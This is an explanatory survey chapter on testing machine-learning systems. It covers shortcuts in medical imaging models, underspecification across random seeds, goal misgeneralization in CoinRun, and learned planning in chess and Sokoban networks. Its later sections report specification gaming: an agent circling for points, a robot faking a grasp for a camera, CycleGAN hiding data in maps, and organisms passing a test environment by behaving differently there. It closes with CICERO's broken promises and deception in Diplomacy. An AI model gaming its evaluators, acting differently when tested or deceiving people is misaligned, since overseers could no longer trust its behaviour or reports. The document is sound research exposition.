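If a model can still detect a disease after an examiner covers the part of the image where the disease would appear, it must be using something else. *Mask of Truth* describes this test on chest X-rays and photographs of the back of the eye. There was strong evidence of shortcuts in the chest X-ray models, but no sign of them in the scores of the models that use the eye photographs to detect glaucoma, an eye disease.

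The glaucoma result does not rule out a shortcut, since a confounder can lie in the same place as the disease. Both glaucoma and ageing change the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, so a model that relies on the disc could be estimating the patient's age instead of detecting glaucoma. Masking works best when the shortcut is confined to one area, but differences between hospitals often spread across the image. In the pneumonia study, an average of 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 percent certainty, so covering the metal token would have achieved little. Masked images are also unlike the training images, and the outline of the mask may reveal the shape of the organ beneath it.

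Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output, have the same weakness. They show where those parts are, but not which property of them the model used. They can also look meaningful when there is nothing to find. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* reports spurious maps for the networks that predicted from knee images whether people ate beans.

Changing one property of the input while keeping the rest fixed is more informative, as when researchers worsened one finding in the bladder cancer records or changed an applicant's gender. This is easy with a table or text, but it is much harder to make an X-ray look as though it came from another hospital without changing anything medically important.

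### What a model encodes and what it uses

A foundation model turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, and developers train a small classifier on those features for each task. If the features record which hospital an image came from, every classifier built on them can use that information. In June 2026 researchers from the Berlin institute BIFOLD, the company Aignostics and other institutions published PathoROB, a benchmark that measures this in models for tissue slides. It contains around 100,000 small images from 34 medical centres. The researchers tested 20 widely used models and could identify the hospital from their features with 88 to 98 percent accuracy.

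PathoROB's *robustness index* measures whether a model gives similar features to images of the same type of tissue, regardless of hospital (a score close to 1), or to images from the same hospital, regardless of tissue (close to 0). *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) notes that the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877. Models trained on more data tended to score higher. In the earlier study that introduced the index, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), biology affected the features more than the hospital did in only one of ten models, and only slightly.

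These figures describe what the features contain, but a classifier does not necessarily use all of it. For example, networks can identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, but this alone does not show that a pneumonia score depends on race. Showing that requires evidence from the predictions themselves. The PathoROB researchers found such evidence in one model, which confidently labelled a clearly malignant piece of tissue as normal because it came from a hospital that the model had associated with healthy tissue. The earlier study also traced classification errors to images of other tissue types from the same hospital.

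An examiner can test more directly whether a system uses a feature by erasing it and measuring how much accuracy is lost. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap*, did this with age and sex in six foundation models for eye photographs and chest X-rays. A property such as age corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of features. Sharma removed the directions for age and sex, then retrained the disease classifiers on what was left. The AUC fell by between 0.008 and 0.090 in all 12 combinations of model, dataset and disease.

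There are two possible reasons for such a loss. The classifier may have used age as a shortcut, treating older-looking eyes as diseased because the ill patients in the data were older. Or the disease may change the eye in some of the same ways as ageing, so that erasing age also erases real signs of disease. Sharma calls the second possibility an *overlap*, and devised a test to separate it from a shortcut:

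1. Pair each ill patient with a healthy patient of the same sex whose age differs by no more than two years. Age and sex now say almost nothing about who is ill.
2. Retrain the classifier on these pairs, erase age and sex again, and measure the change in AUC.
3. Shuffle age and sex randomly among the patients and repeat the erasure, because removing any two directions can cost a little accuracy.
4. Subtract the average change in the shuffled runs from the change in step 2, and repeat the whole procedure with 20 different pairings.

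excess cost = change in AUC (real age and sex) − average change in AUC (shuffled age and sex)

The excess loss should be about zero for a shortcut, which stops working in the matched pairs, and negative for an overlap, which should persist. Sharma found no excess loss larger than 0.005, the smallest difference the test can reliably detect, and concluded that all 12 losses were best explained as shortcuts. In the dataset with the largest loss, matching 79 pairs on age was enough to remove it. The classifiers still reached AUCs of 0.72 to 0.80 on those pairs, so they had learned real signs of glaucoma as well. Matching on age alone would have made four of the other shortcuts look like biology, because they depended partly on sex.

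The study does not settle whether such overlaps exist. When Sharma artificially added one that lowered performance by 0.125 on the full data, the excess drop was only 0.007, because the classifier had rebuilt most of the erased information from other features. A small natural overlap could easily go undetected. The study also did not test race, and its matching did not control for the hospital or the scanner.

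The results are good evidence that you can't reliably tell how much a model uses a trait from how strongly the model encodes it. In the smaller eye dataset, features from the model RETFound accounted for 65 percent of the variation in age, compared with 34 percent for features from another model, DINOv2. Yet erasing age and sex reduced DINOv2's performance more, by 0.090 compared with 0.057 for RETFound.

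Erasure can be incomplete. After Sharma's procedure, linear classifiers could no longer predict age from the features, which is the usual sign of success. But a small neural network could still predict from RETFound's features whether patients in the larger eye dataset were 60 or older, with an AUC of 0.715, compared with 0.722 before erasure. So if a flexible classifier loses no accuracy after such an erasure, the examiner cannot conclude that it never used age.

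### Failing groups behind a good average

Shortcuts tend to harm particular patients, and an overall score can hide this. Suppose a hospital has 100 X-rays of collapsed lungs, 80 of which show a chest tube used to treat the condition. A model finds all 80 cases with a tube but only 8 of the 20 without one. It detects 88 percent of the collapsed lungs overall, but only 40 percent of those in untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

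An overall AUC can be more misleading than an ordinary average, because it also includes comparisons between groups. It can therefore be higher than the AUC in every group. The pneumonia model, for example, had an AUC of 0.931 overall but only 0.805 and 0.733 in the two hospitals. An overall AUC can also stay almost the same while a shortcut gets worse. When Sharma fine-tuned RETFound on the smaller eye dataset, the AUC hardly moved, from 0.826 to between 0.827 and 0.837. But among healthy eyes, the correlation between the glaucoma score and the patient's age rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50, so more healthy older people would have received high scores.

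The obvious remedy is to report results for each group, but figures for small groups are unreliable. If a system detects 8 of 20 cases, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 64 percent. An examiner who checks dozens of groups will also find some that look bad by chance. Dawood and colleagues recommend choosing the groups in advance and calculating how many patients each one needs. But hospitals do not always record the detail that defines a group, such as whether an X-ray shows a chest tube.

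### Removing a shortcut

Developers can reduce a model's dependence on a confounder once they know about it. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, a 2026 paper from the company Waiv, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues fine-tuned ten foundation models for tissue slides and raised the models' average robustness index from 0.72 to 0.87. The models' overall performance on other benchmarks also improved. One model, Phikon-v2, had grouped lymph node images by hospital and not by whether they contained cancer. After fine-tuning, it grouped them by cancer and not by hospital, even though the fine-tuning had used no images from those hospitals. The best model scored 0.924 on the robustness index and the weakest only 0.630, so some influence of the hospital remained.

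*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compares several repairs. One shows the model rare combinations of illness and confounder more often during training. For example, if most of the ill patients in a dataset are men, the model sees the ill women repeatedly. Other methods move information about the confounder (here, the patient's sex) into a separate part of the model's features, or remove it. Combining the two approaches worked best. These methods require developers to know the confounder for every training image, and the first also requires at least a few examples of each combination. If a dataset takes all its COVID-19 patients from one source and all its other patients from another, some combinations are missing, so developers would have to collect new images.

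## Testing which rule or goal the system learned when several fit the data

The shortcuts in the X-ray models raised their held-out scores, so training favoured them. Sometimes, though, several rules fit the training data equally well, and which one the finished system follows can depend on something as trivial as the random numbers that set a network's starting weights. Similarly, an agent's behaviour in training may fit several goals, only one of which its developers intended.

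### Many models with the same score

Suppose a health agency wants to forecast an epidemic from its first weeks. In a standard model, each infected person passes the disease to β people a day at the start, when nearly everyone can still catch it, and stays infectious for D days on average. Early infections then grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D. If the case counts show a rate of 0.2, a disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and one with β = 0.7 and D = 2 both fit them perfectly. At the peak of the epidemic, about 30 percent of the population would be infected at the same time with the first disease, but less than 5 percent with the second. Even with perfect case counts from the first weeks, the agency could not determine which peak to expect.

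D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use an epidemic model of this kind to introduce *underspecification*, the situation in which many different models fit the data and score equally well on the held-out test. The expected loss of a model f on cases from a source P is

R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P

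where ℓ measures how far the output f(X) is from the right answer Y. Underspecification causes trouble when training could return two models, f₁ and f₂, such that

R_P(f₁) ≈ R_P(f₂), but R_Q(f₁) ≠ R_Q(f₂)

Here P is the source of the training data, and Q is another source of cases the system may be used on. A held-out test estimates only the loss on P, so it cannot distinguish the two models.

Retraining helps distinguish this problem from the asthma rule. That rule made predictions of the hospital's records more accurate, so every well-trained model should learn it. When the task is underspecified, repeated training runs produce models with different faults, and some of them may be sound. Developers can then demand better behaviour without giving up accuracy on the usual test.

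### Identical training, different behaviour

D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification by training the same system many times. In most of their experiments they changed only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training. They then gave each trained model a *stress test*, which is designed to reveal differences between models that score about the same on the held-out test. The table shows results for four systems, two that classify photographs and two that process English text.

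| Task | Copies | Held-out test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify photographs | 50 | Average accuracy 75.9%, standard deviation 0.1 points | Pixelated photographs: average accuracy 19.7%, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| Classify photographs (larger network) | 30 | Average accuracy 86.2%, standard deviation 0.1 points | Photographs with altered contrast: average accuracy 46.2%, standard deviation 1.9 points |
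| Rate how similar two sentences are | 100 | Correlation with human ratings 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation with the real share of women in each occupation 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Work out whom a pronoun refers to | 100 | Accuracy 96.0% to 96.5% | Correlation with the real share of women in each occupation 0.26 to 0.51 |

The spread in scores between copies was more than 20 times as large on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. Scores on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict which copies would do better on pixelated ones.

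For the sentence task, the researchers paired "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking". A model that made no link between doctors and gender would give both pairs the same rating. Some copies linked occupations to gender much more strongly than others, but the strength of the link was only weakly related to accuracy on the ordinary test, so a model did not need the stereotype to be accurate.

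D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in a medical system that predicts whether a hospital patient will develop acute kidney injury in the next 48 hours. They used records of 703,782 patients from the US Department of Veterans Affairs and trained 15 versions, with five seeds for each of three network designs. All 15 scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on the usual test, which measures how well a system finds true cases with few false alarms.

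Hospital staff take most blood samples in a morning round and order extra ones for patients who need closer watching. The timing and choice of tests therefore depend on hospital routine as well as on how ill the patient is. The researchers shifted the times in the test records and removed blood tests that have no direct role in diagnosing kidney injury. The 15 versions then scored lower, and their scores varied more. In two versions that differed only in their random seed, the changes reversed many decisions about whether to raise an alarm, but the reversals were mostly for different patients or at different times in each version. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without the time of day did just as well on the usual evaluation.

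The evidence from medical images is weaker. Ten copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease differed more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the usual test, and this is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). But the researchers tested only one new camera type and had only 287 images from it.

### Turning the experiment into a test

An examiner can use the same method on a system that is nearly ready for release.

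1. Train several copies, changing only the seed, and check that their held-out scores are close.
2. Build stress tests from what the system has to do in use. Checks for shortcuts, such as scoring groups separately, using data from another source or changing one detail of a case, can all serve as stress tests.
3. Measure the spread between copies on each stress test, and compare it with the spread on the held-out test.
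4. Choose a copy that meets the requirements, or change the training so that more copies do.

In the third step, the examiner has to rule out chance as the explanation, particularly for small groups. D'Amour and colleagues did this for ten copies of a system that classifies skin conditions. The copies' accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall. To test whether chance could explain this, the researchers shuffled the skin-type labels among the images and measured the spread in the resulting random groups. For one of the darker skin types, with 798 images, only 3 percent of shuffles produced as much spread as the real labels. For a lighter type, with 437 images, 29 percent did, so chance could easily explain that result. Because the researchers tested several skin types, even the 3 percent result is only suggestive.

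If every copy fails the stress test in the same way, with similarly poor scores, the fault is probably in the data or the label, and picking another copy will not help.

The held-out score does not help developers choose the final copy. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) argue in *Predicting is not Understanding* that developers cannot use performance on familiar data to select a model for unfamiliar data unless they make further assumptions. Averaging the copies does not solve the problem either, because the average includes copies that behave badly. It is better to choose a copy by its stress-test results and then confirm the choice on new stress cases, because the best of 50 copies probably did well partly by luck. The results apply only to the copy tested, so the examiner has to repeat the stress tests if a developer retrains the system on newer data.

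Passing one stress test is little evidence that a system will pass another. D'Amour and colleagues ran a range of stress tests, including misspelled words and irrelevant phrases, on 100 copies of a system that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Results on different tests were mostly weakly correlated, except when the tests were designed to probe the same weakness. A standard set of tests is therefore a poor substitute for tests built around the system's intended use.

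Changing the seed may also miss alternatives that the data allow, since all the copies may happen to settle on similar rules. Teney and colleagues instead train several models together and penalise them for being alike. For each input they calculate each model's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input would alter the output most. For each pair of models they add a penalty of

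cos²(∇f₁(x), ∇f₂(x))

The penalty is 1 if both models respond to the same change in the input and 0 if the changes they respond to are at right angles. Another penalty discourages the models from responding to changes that never occur in natural images. Without it, the models could differ only in how they respond to meaningless patterns of pixels.

The method produced three models that answer questions about pictures, such as whether a man beside a hammer is wearing glasses. The models gave identical answers on most of the training and validation data but relied on different parts of the picture. This shows that the data do not fully specify the task, but someone who understands the task still has to say which model is right.

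### When a learned shortcut does no harm

A system proven to rely on a shortcut may still work well where people intend to use it. Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, shows this with a model simple enough to solve exactly. The system must predict a label of +1 or −1 from two signals, each also +1 or −1. The stable signal has the same correlation γ with the label everywhere. The shortcut's correlation with the label is ρ_train in the training data and ρ_test where the system is used. A signal with correlation c matches the label with probability (1 + c)/2.

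Li proves that a standard method, logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, ends up following the shortcut whenever ρ_train is greater than γ. In the place of use, the cost of this choice is

error of the shortcut − error of the stable signal = (γ − ρ_test)/2

In Li's example, the stable signal (γ = 0.55) is right 77.5 percent of the time, and the shortcut (ρ_train = 0.80) is right 90 percent of the time in the training data. The trained system follows the shortcut. If the shortcut's correlation falls to 0.70 in use, the system is still right 85 percent of the time, more often than if it followed the stable signal. If the correlation falls to −0.30, the system is right only 35 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing.

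If ρ_train equals γ, the two rules have the same expected error and no held-out test can tell them apart. This is a simple case of underspecification. Li also considers the case where the stable signal is always right. Training still gives the shortcut some weight, but never enough to cause a mistake. Showing that a shortcut influences a system's internal score therefore doesn't show that it changes any decision.

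Real systems have many inputs, and nobody knows the exact value of γ for them. Examiners can still use the model to decide what to measure, which is how strongly the shortcut correlates with the right answer where the system is used. That correlation may change after release, so a shortcut that is harmless at first can become harmful.

### The agent that ran past the coin

If a system takes actions, the examiner has to ask what goal those actions serve. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a system in new conditions competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports an example in CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the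 coin.

In training, the coin always lay at the far right, beside a wall. The levels varied, so the agent had to learn to handle new obstacles. Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random locations. The agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had learned to move right, which had earned the same reward in training as going for the coin.

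An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so the researchers measured how often an invisible coin would be missed. The trained agent missed the real coin slightly less often, which suggests that the coin had some influence. This failure also differs from exploiting a faulty reward, where a system scores highly in a way nobody wanted. The reward in CoinRun was correct, and the agent scored badly on it.

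When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably, and more randomisation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of each training level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. But small variations do not always work, and developers can't know in advance how much variation is enough. In a maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues varied the position of the cheese the agent had to find within an area around the top right corner, and the agent kept using the corner as a guide until that area was quite large.

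Working out which goal an agent has learned takes further tests in which two candidate goals lead to different actions. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, or it might simply have been moving right. To distinguish these goals, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time.

The agent also had a critic, a component that estimates future reward and guides the training of the component that chooses moves. The critic's estimate was highest beside the wall, and across 950 images, a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. The two components had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, so examining the critic alone would have given the wrong answer about how the agent behaves.

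Two other games in the study show how varied such substitutes can be. In one, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line, and the researchers then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. In the other, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained on levels where keys were scarce. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, even though half the keys were useless.

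### When training might produce a planner

The CoinRun agent could have learned a fixed habit of running right. A system that makes plans could be more worrying, because it could find new ways to reach the wrong goal. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, set out a theory of when training might produce such a system. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is an optimiser, since it searches for good weights. If the trained system is also an optimiser, they call it a *mesa-optimizer* and its objective the *mesa-objective*.

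Developers write the reward but not the mesa-objective, which is the goal the trained system actually pursues. Training keeps any mesa-objective that leads to good scores. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent would earn full reward whether it searched for routes to doors or to red things. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that had learned to seek red things would plan an efficient route to the furniture.

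Whether training produces such a system depends partly on how varied the task is. Hubinger and colleagues offer a rough model in which P is the total effort available for training, N is the number of situations that each need a different response, and x is the amount of search that the trained system does in each situation. Training has to spend f(x) to create this ability and divides the rest of its effort among the N situations, so each situation receives

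(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². With 10 situations, the best choice is x = 5, which raises the total for each situation only from 1,000 to 1,002.5. With 100 situations, the best choice is x = 50, which raises it from 100 to 125. With 1,000 situations, the best choice is to devote everything to search (x = 100), which raises it from 10 to 100. These numbers are invented, and Hubinger and colleagues call their formula a toy model, but it explains why learned search should be worthwhile in varied environments.

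A narrow task can still be varied in this sense. Simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, whereas chess players constantly meet positions they have never seen. Pressure towards compact solutions also favours learned search, because a general method for solving mazes can take less space than a list of every turn in one long maze. So does memory, which lets a system continue a calculation from one step to the next. A limit on computing time makes learned search less likely, since search takes longer than applying a ready-made rule.

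### Planning inside chess and Sokoban networks

This was mostly theory in 2019, but researchers have since found planning inside networks that play a single game. Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, normally combines a neural network with a separate program that searches through future moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search program and studied the network alone. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a smaller version did not, because these likely required looking ahead.

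The network keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues replaced the numbers for one square with those from a slightly altered position and measured the effect on the network's choice. The square the player would move to after the opponent's reply was unusually important. Replacing its numbers in one middle layer had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct move from 50 to 13 percent. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal numbers, and it identified this later move with 92 percent accuracy.

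These results come from puzzles with one clearly best line of play, so they do not show that the network looks ahead in every position. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, but that its look-ahead behavior varies greatly with the position.

More detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error without a built-in model of how the game works. They counted its behaviour as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences,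 and acted on them.

The researchers used probes to read from the network which way it would push a box off each square. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network sometimes dropped a blocked route and formed a longer one. Its plans improved when the researchers made the network stand still for five steps at the start. They then altered its plans by changing the numbers in the final layer, using levels with a short route and a long one. These changes made the player take the long route in 98.8 percent of attempts and push a box the long way in 80.6 percent. Random changes of similar size succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1 percent.

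Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that the network's plan predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. They also found that it often moves in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute before it pushes a box.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues then worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). Parts of the network that they call path channels hold a map of where each box will go. Certain weights extend a route one square at a time, and when a route hits a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases it. When the researchers repeatedly wiped the stored contents of the 59 path channels, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 percent. Wiping the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5 percent, while wiping 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced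 it by 41.3 percent.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist, and that this network is one. Its internal objective differs from the reward, though they describe the difference as benign. In training, the player lost 0.1 points for each step, but the values in the path channels don't depend on a route's length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because that route connects a box to a target sooner.

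Together these studies are strong evidence that training can produce a narrow system that plans without anyone programming it to. The networks planned toward the goals their developers intended, winning at chess and moving boxes onto targets, so the studies are not evidence of a harmful objective.

### Do these systems have goals?

Sceptics can object that talk of goals adds nothing to a description of behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues note that a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. An observer could say its goal is to behave like a bottle cap, but that would not help them predict anything new. "Run right and jump over things" may likewise be a complete account of the CoinRun agent. Langosco and colleagues state that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

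They do, however, offer a way to decide when a goal is the better explanation. For the path τ that a system takes, they compare p_agt(τ), the probability of that path if the system is pursuing some goal, with p_dev(τ), its probability if the system is following a fixed policy that need not serve any goal. Goal misgeneralization requires a low reward and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). In a small grid world, this measure gave a 99.99 percent probability of goal-directed behaviour for a system that reliably went to where its target used to be, and about 7 percent for a system that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The calculation needs a list of possible goals and a judgement of how likely each one is, and it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

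Finding a planner inside the network does not fully answer the sceptics either. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but they concede that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one. For example, the Sokoban network's choice of shorter routes looks like a preference from outside, but it comes from the speed at which routes grow.

The best evidence for caution comes from the chess network. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move the network would have chosen at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the correct move but the final output was wrong. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found worked normally in these positions. But 87.3 percent of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the later layers increasingly favoured safe play.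 When the researchers pushed the network's internal numbers away from safe play, it solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles.

An examiner who found the winning plan inside the network and predicted its move from that alone would have been wrong in all 8,648 positions. Evidence of planning can suggest which stress tests to run, but the examiner still has to run them on the finished system.

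## Looking for high scores reached by unintended means

A system engaged in *specification gaming* scores well on the stated objective, but by means its designers did not want. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, scored badly once the coin moved. In specification gaming, the program computes the reward exactly as the designers wrote it, but what they wrote differs slightly from what they wanted. A poor proxy label leaves a similar gap, but a system that acts can widen it, because training searches for the behaviour that scores best, which may be behaviour nobody would call success.

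### Four cases

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect this, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20 percent more on average than human players, despite repeatedly catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way.

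To see why training leads to circling, suppose that finishing the race earns 1,000 points and circling earns 1,200. An agent that circles with probability p and otherwise finishes the race has an expected score of 1,000 + 200p. Every change that raises this score also makes the agent less likely to finish, and the score is highest when p is 1 and the agent always circles.

DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a *shaping reward*, which pays an agent for steps on the way to a goal because a reward only at the end is hard to learn from. Shaping rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are potential-based, meaning that they have the form

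F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s and s′ are the situations before and after a step, Φ rates how promising each situation is, and γ sets how quickly later rewards lose value. If γ is 1, moving from a situation rated 3 to one rated 5 adds 2 points and moving back subtracts 2, so a full circle adds nothing, whereas the CoastRunners targets gave points on every circle.

One remedy OpenAI proposed was to have people judge the behaviour. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They trained a reward model to predict the answers with the formula

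P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model assigns to the two clips. If R₁ is larger by 2, the predicted chance that a person prefers clip 1 is 88 percent. The agent then learned to maximise the model's reward. A simulated robot learned to do backflips this way from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot whose reward depended on what looked right to a person watching through a camera. The robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it instead placed its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

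Gaming can also occur in a system that takes no actions. CycleGAN converts one kind of image into another, and Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turns a photograph x into a map, and another, G, turns a map y into a photograph. Training penalises images that do not look like real maps or photographs. It also requires each image to survive a round trip, by penalising

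‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

Converting each photograph to a map and back was meant to force the map to show what was in the photograph. Many photographs, with different trees and roof colours, correspond to the same map, so the round trip should lose detail. But a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared perfectly in the reconstructed photograph, even though the map showed that area as solid grey.

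When Chu and colleagues increased the contrast of the generated maps, they found a faint, fine-grained signal in areas that had looked empty. Adding random noise too faint to see, with a standard deviation of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, disrupted the reconstructed photographs almost as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG file also destroyed the reconstruction. The first network had learned to hide the photograph's details in the map, and the second had learned to read them. Together they met both requirements while the map looked normal to a person.

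*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects similar stories from researchers who evolve computer programs. These programs copy themselves with random mutations, and the more successful ones leave more descendants. One of the researchers, Charles Ofria, wanted to study how such digital organisms adapt to harmful mutations, without letting them evolve to replicate faster. He set the system to pause at every mutation, measure the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and eliminate the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

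Replication rates stayed level at first, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. So they passed the test and then replicated faster than their parents in the main environment.

Ofria responded by drawing the test inputs from the same random distribution as those in the main environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. Certain tasks allowed an organism to replicate faster, and the organisms had evolved to perform them at random, only some of the time. An organism that performs a task with probability p passes a single test with probability 1 − p, and then benefits in the main environment with probability p. The product, p(1 − p), is largest when p is one half. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each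 line of descent and eliminating, in real time, any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors.

Ofria's filter removed organisms that replicated quickly while he was measuring them, so those that replicated quickly only at other times could spread. The organisms did not need to know they were being tested. Any developer who repeatedly discards systems that fail a test, and keeps breeding or training from those that pass, risks the same result.

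Lehman and colleagues selected their stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection does not show how often gaming happens. But there is a theoretical reason to expect opportunities for it. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* defines two reward functions as unhackable if increasing one can never decrease the other. If an agent can choose any behaviour, including random mixtures, then two rewards that rank behaviours differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, which gives the agent nothing to learn from. Useful unhackable pairs exist when the agent has a finite set of behaviours to choose from. A score might therefore be safe for a boat that picks one of three fixed routes but unsafe for one that steers freely. The theorem does not establish whether training will find the behaviour on which the two rewards disagree.

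### CICERO and its promises

A system that deals with people can score well by misleading them. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private, then move at the same time, and they may break their promises. Meta's system CICERO played 40 online games in 2022 against 82 people who were not told which games included an AI. Its average score was 25.8 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for its opponents.

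Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* how they tried to keep CICERO honest. A planning component predicts what the other players will do and chooses CICERO's moves. A language model then writes messages based on those moves. To teach it the link between messages and moves, the researchers labelled past human messages using a model trained only on turns when players seemed to be telling the truth. Filters removed many of the messages that contradicted the plan. The researchers concluded that CICERO was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy* reports that Mike Lewis, one of CICERO's developers, wrote that it was designed to "never intentionally backstab" but that "sometimes it changes its mind".

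Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, read transcripts of the games and disagreed. In one game CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and told Germany once England was convinced. Park and colleagues argue that CICERO cannot have just changed its mind, because it planned the betrayal before it made the promise. They also found that it agreed to a demilitarised zone with England and soon after proposed that Germany attack England. In another game, a player asked where CICERO had been during a ten-minute outage, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

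The system's design suggests several ways this could happen. CICERO recalculated its plan every time it sent or received a message, so a promise could match the plan when CICERO made it but not a minute later. The planner chose only the moves for the current turn. A model that imitates human players supplied the intended moves for later turns, so nothing tied a promise about those turns to what the planner would choose. The language model also made mistakes, and in a small test the filter for messages that contradicted the plan caught only 65 percent of them. The North Sea promise could have come from any of these weaknesses, and the transcript does not show which. To find out, an examiner would have to compare the promise with the moves CICERO intended when it sent the message.

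Another filter did reward concealment. It estimated how all the players would act after each possible message and discarded messages that would worsen CICERO's expected result. If CICERO was about to attack someone, a message revealing the attack would help the victim defend, so the filter would tend to remove it. In Popular Science's *Meta's new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world*, Noam Brown, one of the developers, said that early versions lied more and played worse, and that the team filtered out the most extreme deception. He added that the bot would still "strategically leave out information". CICERO could therefore mislead a victim even if every sentence it sent was true.

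A few transcripts cannot show how often this happened. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 new games in which people knew they were playing against a bot. They counted a commitment as broken when a player said it would make a move and then did not order it.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments detected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO to humans | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% |
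| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% |
| Humans to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Humans to humans | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

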